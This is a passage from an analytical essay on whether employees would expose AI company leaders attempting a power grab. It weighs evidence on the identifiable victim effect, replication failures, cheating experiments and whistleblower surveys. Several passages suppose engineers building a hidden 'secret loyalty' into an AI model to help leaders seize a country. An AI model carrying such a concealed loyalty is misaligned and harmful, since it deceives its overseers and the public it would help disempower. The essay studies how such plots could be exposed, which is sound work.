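Identifying a victim normally means giving information about them, so donors may be responding to that information rather than to identification itself. Someone who gives more to a four-year-old called Anna may simply like helping four-year-olds. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the victim and varying only whether the victim had already been chosen, either by chance or by a charity.

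In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each began a game with $10 in tokens. Half then lost their tokens by drawing a card, and those who kept theirs could share them with a loser whom they knew only as a number. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it immediately after deciding. All players remained anonymous. Givers who drew the number first shared $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who decided first.

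The second experiment took place at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places. Researchers paid 234 people $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that helps needy families build homes. The letter described four families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the house but did not reveal which. In the other, it was about to choose. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not. In the hospital example, the equivalent comparison is between a model that has already picked tomorrow's victim, without the engineer knowing whom, and a model that will pick in the morning.

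Researchers compare such gaps by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual gifts vary. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations in the laboratory and about 0.26 in the field. The field result only just met the usual test of statistical significance.

In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked whether identification still matters when there are several victims. Participants read about either one or eight sick children who needed expensive treatment to survive. Some also saw identifying details, mainly a picture. Participants contributed considerably more to the single child when the child was identified, but identifying the eight children made essentially no difference.

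If they are right, premise 2 holds only for one victim at a time, which makes it much less useful to the pessimist. Theranos had thousands of patients and Boeing's aircraft carried thousands of passengers, so an insider at either company faced many potential victims, as an insider would in a power grab. The closest either case comes to a single identified victim is a patient whose doctor complained to Rosendorff.

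In the best-known experiment, from *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete a survey and invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read facts about starvation in Africa, while others saw a photograph of a little girl and read a short description of her. Half of each group first read a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

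| | Gift after reading about the girl | Gift after reading the statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lesson beforehand | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson beforehand | $1.36 | $1.26 |

People who had not had the lesson gave the girl more than twice as much as they gave in response to the statistics. The gap almost vanished among those who had the lesson, because they gave less to the girl and no more in response to the statistics. Small and colleagues expected this because they thought careful reasoning would dampen sympathy for the girl but could not create sympathy for a statistic. They also ran an experiment that tried to put people in a calculating frame of mind, and concluded overall that deliberation lowers gifts to identified victims without raising gifts to statistical ones.

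The comparison is less clean than the one in the Pittsburgh letters, because the girl differs from the statistics both in having a face and a story and in being one person instead of millions. But the result of the lesson weakens the pessimist's case. Whistleblowers usually have far more time to reflect, as Cheung and Pierson did, than someone holding an envelope in a student centre. If one paragraph can remove the extra generosity towards the girl, months of worry and legal advice might do the same. After that much thought, an insider would then be no less likely to act for the public than for a named patient. This gives no reason to expect more disclosure, though, because the lesson made people in this experiment less generous overall.

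### Why identification might matter

The effect is usually explained by emotion. Kogut and Ritov's participants reported the most distress when they read about a single identified child. Distress is one's own discomfort, while sympathy is concern for the other person, but both could lead to a gift. Small and colleagues connect the effect with theories that separate quick, feeling-based judgement from slower calculation. On this view, people respond emotionally to a specific person but calculate when given a number.

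Emotion can also work against the victim. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* describes evidence that identifying victims can reduce helping when people can blame them for their predicament. Small and Loewenstein later found that people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished the identified ones more severely. A power grab may lack identified victims, but an engineer who discovers it probably knows which executive to be angry with.

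The direct evidence for the emotional explanation is mixed. In the experiment with the little girl, people who read about her did not report reliably stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings were more closely correlated with donations among those who read about the girl (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups). That fits the theory, but Small and colleagues call it only suggestive.

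A rival explanation concerns the share of a group that is at risk. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the effect, which Small and Loewenstein describe:

- an identified victim is more vivid;
- the harm to an identified victim is certain, while the harm to a statistical one is only probable;
- people judge an identified case after the event, when it's easier to assign blame;
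- an identified victim makes up the whole of the group that people have in mind.

Only the last of these received strong support. The relevant quantity is

share = number of people harmed ÷ number of people in the group one has in mind.

Ten deaths are 5% of a village of 200 but 0.0001% of a country of ten million, and people find the village's loss much worse. Jessica McClure was the only person in danger, so she made up 100% of her group.

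This explanation suggests the opposite for a power grab. If the leaders of an AI company took over a country, everyone in it would lose their say in how it is run, so the share would again be 100%. For a faulty blood test that misleads one customer in fifty, the share is 2%. The power grab should therefore trouble an insider more than the blood test does, even though she can't name a single victim. That depends on which group she has in mind, though citizens do readily think of their country as a group. The research also concerned lives saved and lost, so it is a guess that people would treat the loss of a vote in the same way.

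### How the average shrank

The early experiments were small, and the effect shrinks when researchers pool the evidence. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. That is a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, a sixth of the gap in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment. If gifts varied as much as they did in the Pittsburgh field experiment, the gap would be about 23 cents. The three studies best able to detect an effect found almost none. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

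This is what one would expect if journals mostly printed small studies that found something. With *n* people in each of two groups, a difference counts as statistically significant only if it exceeds roughly

1.96 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With 38 people in each group, an observed effect must be at least about 0.45 to reach significance. If the true effect were 0.1, a study this size could reach significance only by overstating it at least fourfold. Detecting a true effect of 0.1 four times out of five would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. So a dozen small successful studies can all be honest work and still greatly exaggerate the effect, because the unsuccessful ones went unpublished.

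Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's studies with a method that corrects for publication bias, of which they found moderate evidence. Their corrected average correlation was 0.002, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.004, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Such corrections rely on assumptions about the missing studies, but the largest studies needed little correction and already showed effects near zero.

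Even if the average effect is near zero, there could be a real effect in favourable conditions. Lee and Feeley found that identifying the victim had a larger effect when the victim was a young child than an adult, and the famous experiments mostly used a single child. The best way to check is to rerun those experiments with many more people.

### Running the experiments again

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with the little girl, using hypothetical gifts, and found no sign that people favoured her. In the original, identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts that other factors left unexplained. In the repeat, the estimate was zero, with a plausible range up to 0.3%.

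*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison of giving to one child with giving to eight. It recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions set in advance. The original had little more than a hundred students in Jerusalem. Participants read that either one child or eight children would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a new drug, and some also saw names, ages and pictures. Everyone then imagined having just earned $5 and chose how much of it to give.

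Gifts averaged about $3 whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not the children were identified. Identification didn't raise distress or sympathy either. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures were slightly distorted and that they capped gifts at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum. The cap could hide how much more generous people would have given, and in one group about 36% gave the maximum. But Small and colleagues found their large gap with the same $5 cap, so the cap alone is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate.

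Only nationality changed how much participants gave. Those who read that the identified children were Russian gave less than those who knew nothing about the children, though the differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. This matters for a power grab because most of the victims would be the insider's compatriots, or at least people she lives among. If closeness matters more than identification, a coup at home should give an insider a stronger motive to disclose than harm to named strangers abroad.

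A less encouraging result is that people gave no more money to help eight dying children than to help one. A pessimist could reasonably say that the huge number of people a coup would harm might add little to an insider's motivation.

No one has run a decisive follow-up study. FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entries for *Sympathy and callousness* and *The "identified victim" effect* each list a single replication, and both failed. The atlas is incomplete, so other attempts may exist.

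### New studies and real money

Studies that use hypothetical gifts have an obvious weakness, because people can imagine being generous without giving up any money. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024) used real money. It was a registered report, in which researchers submit their hypotheses and analysis before they see any results, and it involved 3,671 people across two studies. Each participant chose either 60 pence for themselves and 10 pence for a child in poverty, or 50 pence for each of them. The generous choice cost the participant 10 pence and gave the child 40 pence more.

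*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people in total, all using hypothetical donations. In the first, people imagined that a kindergarten had asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families, and some participants saw a picture of one of the children.

| Test | What identification meant | Victim identified | Victim not identified |
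| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vu and colleagues, first study | Researchers had already drawn the child, whom participants knew only by a number | 93% chose generously | 92% chose generously |
| Vu and colleagues, second study | Name, age, gender, nationality and photograph | 91% chose generously | 93% chose generously |
| Moche and colleagues, first study | Photograph of one child | $64 on average | $73 on average |

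None of these differences is statistically significant. But the results of Vu and colleagues are hard to interpret because over 90% of people were generous even to a child they knew nothing about, so identifying the child could have made few more people generous. Vu and colleagues attribute this to the low price of generosity and suggest repeating the test with a higher one.

The researchers originally wanted to learn whether people give more to an identified child out of concern or out of guilt. They hid the child's payoff from some participants, who knew only that there was an even chance that the option better for themselves was also better for the child. These participants could reveal the child's payoff with one free click. Someone who cares about the child should click, while someone who gives only to avoid feeling guilty would rather not know. If guilt explained the extra help for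 identified children, that extra help should shrink when people could stay ignorant. But the study found no extra help for identified children, so the question remains open.

When the payoffs were hidden, more than half of the participants who could click to reveal them chose not to, and the share of generous choices fell from over 90% to roughly 60%. Knowing who the child was made no reliable difference to whether people looked. An engineer who finds an odd log file can likewise choose not to investigate, and then the identity of the victims never affects her decision. This is a reason for pessimism about disclosure, but it applies equally when the problem is a faulty medical device.

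Moche and colleagues found that giving a child a name and a short story (Laura, aged four, whose parents can't afford presents) didn't increase donations, although people in a companion study reported stronger emotions when they saw more identifying detail. They then tried to strengthen the effect with mental imagery, but donations again didn't change. In a fourth study, about treating childhood cancer, a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died drew smaller donations than a plain description of the hospital's work, perhaps because people thought their money could no longer help that child.

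The imagery result is relevant to the other meaning of "picture" in premise 1, where an insider vividly imagines what will happen to somebody. Vivid imagination may make her feel worse without making her do more. A whistleblower who says she felt dreadful for the patients may be right about the feeling but mistaken about how much it contributed to her decision.

One technique in these studies did make people respond to larger numbers. Moche and colleagues first asked some participants what they would give to one child, then what they would give to all 20. In the first study, these people offered about $90 for the group, compared with $47 from people asked only about the group. Someone trying to convey the scale of a coup might similarly ask what protecting one citizen's vote would be worth, and then how many citizens there are.

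Before the 2024 replications, *The elusive power of the individual victim* had also reported no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in donations, volunteering or support for policies. One possible reason it gives is that the researchers had not measured whether people thought their help would achieve anything. This belief corresponds to the chance of success in Near and Miceli's account.

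A more recent study, *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (van Houwelingen and van Dijke, 2025), suggests that the answer depends on how much the donor values loyalty. The researchers offered 299 people a 50 pence bonus that they could keep or donate. Some read that their money would serve breakfast to children who would otherwise go to school hungry, and others that it would address hunger among children. In their analysis, the abstract version raised more from people who did not value loyalty especially highly. The concrete version did better only among those who scored more than 2.2 standard deviations above the average on loyalty, about one person in 75 if scores follow a bell curve.

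That would be encouraging for disclosure, since it suggests that an abstract cause can appeal to people who care more about impartiality than about their own group. But it doesn't test the effect of identified victims, because neither appeal singled out a child. The evidence is also weaker than that summary suggests. Average gifts were slightly higher for the concrete appeal (24 pence against 22), so the abstract appeal's advantage appears only in the statistical model. In the next experiment, people prompted to think concretely also shared slightly more on average.

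### From donors to insiders

After these failed replications, premise 2 has little support as a general rule about how people treat strangers. Anyone who still holds it needs a reason to think that insiders differ from donors, and there are two plausible reasons.

First, an insider may know the victims. In the experiments, an identified victim is a stranger with a photograph, or just a number on a slip of paper. A laboratory director who keeps hearing about one patient from the patient's doctor, or an engineer whose sister flies on the aircraft, has a relationship with the victim, which these experiments never tested. The lower gifts to Russian children suggest that closeness has some effect, so the pessimist can still make the narrower claim that people act for those they know. But the victims of a power grab would include the insider's family and friends, so this claim doesn't clearly favour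 silence either.

The second reason is that whistleblowers face a far greater sacrifice than donors do. One could argue that identification matters only when helping requires a large sacrifice, because nearly everyone helps when it requires little, as Vu and colleagues found. One could also argue that a large enough sacrifice outweighs any small difference in sympathy. Near and Miceli's account, as simplified earlier, helps show when each argument is right. Suppose an insider values stopping the wrongdoing at 100, puts the harm from retaliation at 30, and thinks retaliation has an even chance of happening. Suppose also that an identified victim raises the value of stopping the wrongdoing by 60%, which is roughly the gap Small and Loewenstein found in the laboratory and far more than later evidence supports.

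| Chance that disclosure works | Push to disclose, statistical victims | Push to disclose, identified victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 − 15 = 5 | 32 − 15 = 17 |
| 5% | 5 − 15 = −10 | 8 − 15 = −7 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A victim's identity changes only the value of success, so it matters less when success is less likely. It could change the decision only for someone already close to disclosing, and only if the effect were much larger than the replications suggest.

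Experiments with donation appeals can't test either motive for disclosure. Experiments in which people cheat, or decide whether to report a cheater, are closer to the insider's choice.

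## Whether the kind of victim changes how people treat wrongdoing

Premise 3 extends the identifiable victim effect from giving money to reporting wrongdoing. The effect on donations has largely failed to replicate, but the premise could still be true, because an identified victim might make a wrong look worse or silence feel more shameful without making anyone more generous.

The available evidence is indirect and comes from people who judged a stranger's conduct, people who had a chance to cheat, and employees who answered surveys about wrongdoing at work. A direct test would show employees the same wrongdoing with and without an identified victim and compare how many report it.

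### Judging a wrong

The clearest support for premise 3 used to come from *Nameless + harmless = blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010). In five laboratory studies, participants rated behaviour as more unethical, and were readier to punish it, when the victims were identifiable and also when it happened to turn out badly. Gino and colleagues argued that neither fact should matter to someone who otherwise has the same information.

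If this were right, it would support the pessimist's view, because an insider who finds a wrong less serious when it has no identifiable victims might never consider disclosing it.

Max Bazerman, one of the paper's three authors, wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino record who collected the data for their joint work. Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had access to the raw data. He also took part when Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated one of the studies. In the original, participants judged a decision more harshly when bad luck made it turn out badly, especially if the victim was identified. The main analysis of the repeat, which the researchers had fixed in advance, did not confirm this.

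The pessimist should not rely on *Nameless+harmless=blameless*. One of its studies failed to replicate, though that does not prove the other four wrong. FORRT's replication atlas lists no other attempt in its entry for the paper, and Bazerman says he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

### Cheating one person or several

In cheating experiments, participants can gain real money at somebody else's expense. *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) asked students to predict the result of each of 20 coin tosses, toss the coin themselves, and then report whether they had been right. Each success they claimed earned them two shekels, about 50 cents, and took money from an opponent's account. The researchers paid one student in ten, chosen at random. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest students would have claimed ten successes on average.

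The opponent was either one person or a group of four. Each member of the group lost as much as a single opponent would have, so cheating the group did four times as much damage in total. Students in some experiments knew only how much the group would lose altogether, while students in others also knew how much each member would lose.

| Successes claimed, on average | One opponent | Four opponents, only the total loss stated | Four opponents, loss to each also stated |
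| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment (142 students) | 10.82 | 11.49 | – |
| Second experiment (152 students) | 12.32 | – | 12.11 |
| Third experiment (109 students) | 10.62 | 11.57 | 10.84 |

Students cheated a group more than an individual when they knew only the total loss, and about equally when they knew how much each person would lose. Amir and colleagues think that students who see only the total can tell themselves that each person loses very little.

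The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between one opponent and four is about 0.3 standard deviations in both the first and third experiments, but a plain comparison of the averages isn't statistically significant in either. Amir and colleagues got significant results from models that also accounted for how intuitively or analytically each student tended to think. The two experiments combined would just reach significance, so there may be a real effect, but a much larger study could easily find a smaller one, as happened with donations.

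The single opponent was just as anonymous as the four, so the effect, if it is real, comes from spreading harm thinly and not from leaving victims unidentified. It would matter most for the employees whose help a chief executive needs. An engineer who agrees to help build a hidden loyalty into an AI model contributes to harming a whole country, but she can easily tell herself that her part does almost no harm to each citizen. Telling her what one citizen would lose might restrain her. It could also backfire when each person would lose only a little, because in the second experiment students cheated somewhat more when their opponents had less to lose from it.

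*The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (2016) reports three experiments on anonymity itself. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims than from identifiable ones, split a payment less fairly with an anonymous partner, and cheated an anonymous person more. In all three, the guilt people expected to feel accounted for the difference. These results support the pessimistic view, although they date from the same period as several donation experiments that later failed to replicate.

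In a newer study, people cheated more when it hurt another participant than when it hurt no other participant, the opposite of what the pessimist would predict. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, recruited people in China online and fixed their main analysis before collecting data from 764 valid participants. Each participant rolled a die three times on a phone and reported the first roll, earning one yuan per point. Some were told that another participant would get the rest of a seven-yuan pot, so claiming a six would leave that person with one yuan. Others had no partner, so cheating could only take money from the experimenters' budget. About 30% cheated when they had a partner, compared with 22% when they didn't.

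The difference is modest and only just reached significance. Cheng and colleagues expected time pressure to increase cheating when the victim was abstract and reduce it when the victim was concrete, but it had no reliable effect. They suggest that having a partner may have turned the task into a contest in which trying to win felt acceptable. The partner was also only a slightly more concrete victim than the budget. When asked how far their play affected someone else's earnings, participants with a partner gave an average of 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the others.

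Older research suggested that deciding quickly and intuitively makes people more likely to cheat when the victim is abstract. Cheng and colleagues point out that many of those studies used techniques, such as tiring out people's self-control, that later proved to have almost no effect. They also see signs that journals were more likely to publish studies that found an effect. So it's unclear whether people cheat concrete victims less.

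Participants in these experiments could expect guilt because they would be doing the harm themselves, and none was a bystander to someone else's cheating. An engineer who discovers a plot would have reason to feel guilty only if she stayed silent. That guilt might well depend on who gets hurt, but these experiments did not measure it.

### What federal employees said would move them

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) presents a 2010 survey answered by more than 40,000 federal employees. One question listed nine considerations and asked how important each would be in encouraging the respondent to report an illegal or wasteful activity. These are six of them.

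| Consideration | Very important | Somewhat important | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The activity might endanger people's lives | 91.2% | 6.0% | 97.2% |
| It was serious in terms of cost to the government | 60.0% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 57.4% | 32.6% | 90.0% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though little money was at stake | 48.5% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
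| The respondent would be protected from reprisal | 59.3% | 2.5% | 61.8% |
| The respondent could receive a cash award | 6.7% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

The totals for the first four considerations look similar because it is easy to call a good reason important. The differences are clearer in the "very important" column, where nearly twice as many people gave that rating to danger to lives as to a serious ethical violation involving little money.

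This gives the pessimist less support than it first appears to, even though a coup might look more like an ethical violation than a threat to anyone's life. The lives in the question belonged to nobody in particular and the activity only "might" endanger them, so respondents gave their highest rating to a harm that was both statistical and uncertain. They seem to have been moved by how bad the harm was, and perhaps by the fact that it was physical. An insider who thinks of a coup as a breach of the constitution may therefore feel less pressure to report it than one who thinks about the violence that could follow, even if neither can name a victim.

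About 82% also said that a serious ethical violation would be a reason to report even when little money was at stake. This is the survey's closest example of wrongdoing without an obvious victim.

In the 2010 column, the answers on protection from reprisal add up to only 77%, while those for every other item add up to about 100%. If the missing answers belong under "somewhat important", the share who called protection very or somewhat important would be about 85% rather than 62%. That would fit the 1992 survey, in which 24% chose "somewhat important". Even without this correction, slightly more people rated protection from reprisal "very important" than gave that rating to the prospect that something would be done.

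This matters because the Board concluded that employees care more about whether their agency will act than about any consequences for themselves. The table supports that conclusion weakly, but a second question supports it better. Respondents were asked what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow. A belief that nothing would be done to stop it would influence 54% of them to at least some extent, compared with 37% for a fear that the agency would suspend, demote or fire them. The most common concerns were whether they had sufficient proof (74%) and whether the matter was serious enough (58%).

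The survey also asked respondents how likely they would be to blow the whistle on different wrongdoers. About 79% said they were very or somewhat likely to report a contractor or vendor, 73% a federal employee outside their work group, 68% a co-worker inside it, 63% a higher-level supervisor, and 62% their own supervisor. Respondents were less willing to report someone close to them, and even less willing if that person had power over them.

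In Small and Loewenstein's *The Devil you Know*, people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than unidentified ones. This may not make an insider more willing to report a chief executive, because people who punish in a laboratory have nothing to lose, whereas a chief executive heads the hierarchy that decides whether the insider keeps her job.

### What people who saw wrongdoing reported

Almost all of those answers were hypothetical. Only 11.1% of respondents had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity, or obtained direct evidence of it, in the previous year. Of those, 4.6%, or about one in 200 of all respondents, said the most serious problem was a danger to public health or safety. The 97% figure is therefore almost no evidence of what people do when lives are in danger.

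In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004) surveyed employees of a large military base about wrongdoing they had seen and what they did about it. Employees who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report it than those who had seen stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination.

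If identified victims prompted people to report wrongdoing, people should report the kinds that have them most. The middle column below is a rough judgement about typical cases, not a finding of the survey.

| What employees saw | Can colleagues usually pick out a victim? | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual harassment | Yes | More often |
| Discrimination | Often | Less often |
| Mismanagement | No | More often |
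| Waste or stealing | No | Less often |
| Safety problems | Not until somebody gets hurt | Less often |

Employees reported discrimination less often than mismanagement, even though discrimination usually has a victim whom colleagues know and mismanagement may harm nobody in particular. These results don't fit Premise 3, but they can't refute it, because the kinds of wrongdoing differed in several other ways. Near and colleagues found that the cost of the wrongdoing, the quality of the evidence, and how comprehensively the organisation retaliated against the whistleblower also varied with the type of wrongdoing.

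Sexual harassment may be a special case because the person who observes it is often its target and may report it to protect herself. Miceli and Near found in 1985 that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing that directly affected them. A power grab would affect the insider too, but it is doubtful whether that counts as being directly affected, because the harm would lie in the future and be shared with millions of people, unlike the immediate and personal harm of harassment.

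Financial fraud offers another comparison because its victims are often investors or taxpayers whom an accountant never meets. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a study of management accountants, again found that the type of wrongdoing affected how likely they were to report it, and that it was related to how serious they thought the issue was. Unlike the military survey, it found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation. The type of wrongdoing could plausibly matter because people see some types as more serious than others, and an insider would see a power grab as very serious if she recognised it.

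There is less evidence linking Jones's components of moral intensity to reporting. A Chinese study, *What influences the public's willingness to report health insurance fraud*, suggests that proximity may matter. The young and middle-aged adults it surveyed were more willing to report fraud in healthcare settings they knew than in ones they didn't. The researchers attribute this to people feeling they belong in familiar settings and being more bothered by unfairness close by.

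The victim of such fraud is an insurance fund, so the harm is highly diffuse. People's willingness to report it depended on how close they felt to the place, not to a victim. An AI company is a familiar setting for its employees, which might make them more willing to report its leaders. But fear of the consequences was related to willingness to report only in the familiar settings, perhaps because people are easier to recognise there. The participants were also members of the public saying what they would do, with no job at risk.

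### Doctors and the patients they knew

Premise 3 should be easiest to support in medicine, because doctors often know the injured patients personally. Some medical whistleblowers do say that harm to patients motivated them. Kruszewski (2005), in *Why We Whistleblowers Are Passionate in Our Convictions*, wrote that whistleblowing "has a human face and tangible features", and described children and adults whom misrepresented drugs had injured or killed. In the same passage, he also listed trial results that companies had kept from scientists. He had victims in mind, but they were a large group of patients rather than one person, and the concealment itself also troubled him.

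*Caveat Medicus* studied 14 clinicians who had published reports of serious, sometimes potentially fatal, reactions to cancer drugs and devices. Their most common motivation was scientific curiosity. One clinician acted after his wife developed a device-linked cancer that later killed her. His case closely fits premise 1, but it was the exception.

These clinicians did not work for the manufacturers, so they were not whistleblowers on Near and Miceli's definition, and publishing findings is a normal part of an academic career. Even so, the manufacturers mostly responded negatively, and officials at the US Food and Drug Administration were supportive in only two instances. The study suggests that people who know the victims may have quite different reasons for speaking. An engineer at an AI company might similarly keep investigating a strange result out of scientific curiosity, and uncover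 a secret loyalty before she has thought about victims.

### Why the answers and the reports differ

Federal employees said that danger to lives would matter most, yet employees at the military base were less likely to report safety problems than mismanagement. The two results come from different groups of people, but the federal employees were also told that lives might be in danger. Someone who notices a safety problem at work usually sees a missing guard rail or an incomplete inspection record. Most such problems never kill anyone, and she has to work out for herself whether this one could.

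The engineer with the odd log file is in the same position. If asked in a survey whether she would report a plot to seize the country, she would surely say yes. But nobody at work will describe it to her as a plot. So her answer, though sincere, would be a poor guide to what she does, for a reason unrelated to whether the victims are identifiable.

A second explanation is that people risk nothing by saying they would report hypothetical wrongdoing. Among the federal employees who had reported wrongdoing, 43% said others had identified them as the source. Of those, about 36% had experienced reprisal or a threat of it. If no unidentified source faced either, roughly 15% of all who reported did. An insider who is one of only five people who know of a plot would have little chance of staying anonymous, so 36% is a better starting point for estimating her risk. Even that may be too low, because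 the leaders of a coup would have far more to lose than a wasteful manager.

This survey makes it hard to tell how far people overstate their willingness to report wrongdoing. About 62% said they would be likely to report their own supervisor. Of those who had observed wrongdoing, 35% told nobody. The other 65% told someone, but the survey's options included relatives and co-workers. A third told their immediate supervisor. The share who told anybody with the authority to act is therefore between 33% and 65%, so the gap between what people say they would do and what they do could be large or almost zero.

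Reports outside the agency were much rarer. At most about 6% of observers went to Congress, the news media, an advocacy group, law enforcement or one of the two federal watchdogs on the list. Most of what they had seen was waste or bad management, which gives people little reason to go to a journalist. Still, reporting a power grab would probably require one of these outside routes.

The belief that nothing will change is the deterrent that appears most consistently in both kinds of evidence. In the federal survey, 90% of respondents said it would be important that something be done. At the military base, the main reason silent observers gave was that they thought nothing could be done. People may find this easier to admit than fear, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But it matches what civil servants told the Board in 1981, and some of the evidence comes from people who actually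 had to decide whether to report. Miceli and Near found that strong evidence and serious wrongdoing also made actual observers more likely to report.

By comparison, premise 3 rests on a few cheating experiments that disagree with each other and a set of judgement studies that one of their authors has abandoned. An effect may exist, but nobody has shown it among people who saw wrongdoing at work and had to choose whether to report it. The pessimist would do better to argue that an insider will lack proof or think reporting is pointless, since both worries would apply just as much if she knew every victim's name.

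Miceli and Near found that whistleblowers were more likely to report to someone outside when their organisation seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. An AI company whose leaders were planning to seize power would fit both conditions. The finding concerns people who had already decided to report, so it doesn't show that more of its employees would speak. It suggests that those who do may recognise that the internal channels are useless and go elsewhere, if there is an outside body that they expect to act.

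## Motives that need no pictured victim: fairness, wider loyalty and anger

Premise 5 is that no other motive makes up for the missing victim. Insiders in ordinary scandals had other motives too, so their presence alone would not refute the premise. Tyler Shultz, for example, could object to cheating on a proficiency test and also worry about patients. If a pictured victim adds something to the value of stopping the wrongdoing, some other motive has to be stronger in a power grab than in an ordinary scandal to make up the difference. The experiments on donors and cheaters suggest that a pictured victim adds little, so the other motive may not need to be much stronger.

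An insider might disclose because she finds the power grab unfair, feels that she owes something to her country or to humanity, or is furious with the person behind it. Each of these motives has a counterpart that could keep her quiet.

### Fairness against loyalty

Psychologists often describe the whistleblower's choice as a trade-off between fairness, meaning treating everyone by the same rules, and loyalty, meaning standing by one's own group. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of this trade-off, run on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

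In the first, 83 people imagined witnessing seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They rated how likely they would be to report the offender if that person were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Willingness also fell steadily with closeness, from 5.32 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative.

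Waytz and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked 142 people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, before answering the same questions about offences.

| Offender | Willingness after writing for fairness | Willingness after writing for loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close relative | 4.44 | 3.56 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
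| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |

Only the first two gaps are statistically significant. The essays had little effect when the offender was a stranger, because people owe strangers little loyalty. When the researchers repeated the study with another 151 people, the results were similar, even though they presented the essays and the questions as separate studies to keep participants from guessing the purpose.

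In a large AI company, most engineers probably know the chief executive only as an acquaintance, so loyalty to him would hold them back less than loyalty to a friend who had helped build the hidden disposition. The few people he trusted with the plan would be closer to him and would also know the most about it.

The last of the five studies gave 157 people a chance to report somebody. They first wrote an essay about either fairness or loyalty among workers on the site. They then saw sloppy work supposedly done by an earlier worker, who had failed to write out the numbers from 1 to 30 as instructed. They rated whether the researchers should block this person from future studies and whether the person had broken the rules. The ratings averaged 4.36 out of 7 among people who had written about fairness and 3.72 among those who had written about loyalty.

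The participants believed they could make somebody lose future work, so the choice had some consequences. But they risked nothing themselves, and the offender was an anonymous stranger. Waytz and colleagues warned in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets.

Later experiments suggest that the essays have a smaller effect than Waytz and colleagues found. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays in two experiments with 393 and 192 people. Those who wrote about fairness were again harsher on a fellow worker, but the differences were not significant. They were only about 0.16 and 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 in the earlier work. The fairness-loyalty trade-off may well be real, but a short essay probably shifts it only slightly.

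Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when someone they knew had done wrong. Half described a case they had reported, and half a case in which they had kept quiet. On a ten-point scale, those who had reported rated fairness at 7.98 as a reason for their decision and loyalty at 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. Participants gave these reasons after the fact, so the ratings have the same weakness as the Theranos insiders' courtroom testimony. The ratings also covered only fairness and loyalty, so participants could not rate concern for a particular victim.

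Fairness may well be a stronger motive for disclosing a power grab than for disclosing ordinary corporate wrongdoing. In the essay instructions that van Houwelingen and colleagues used, justice meant that the same rules apply to everybody and that no one is immune from punishment for breaking them. A chief executive who seizes control of a country breaks this principle about as completely as anyone could, while a company that sells faulty blood tests breaks it only in part, by cheating its regulator. A person can object to someone placing himself above the law without imagining whom he will hurt. No experiment has compared the two cases.

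### Concern for the public among federal employees

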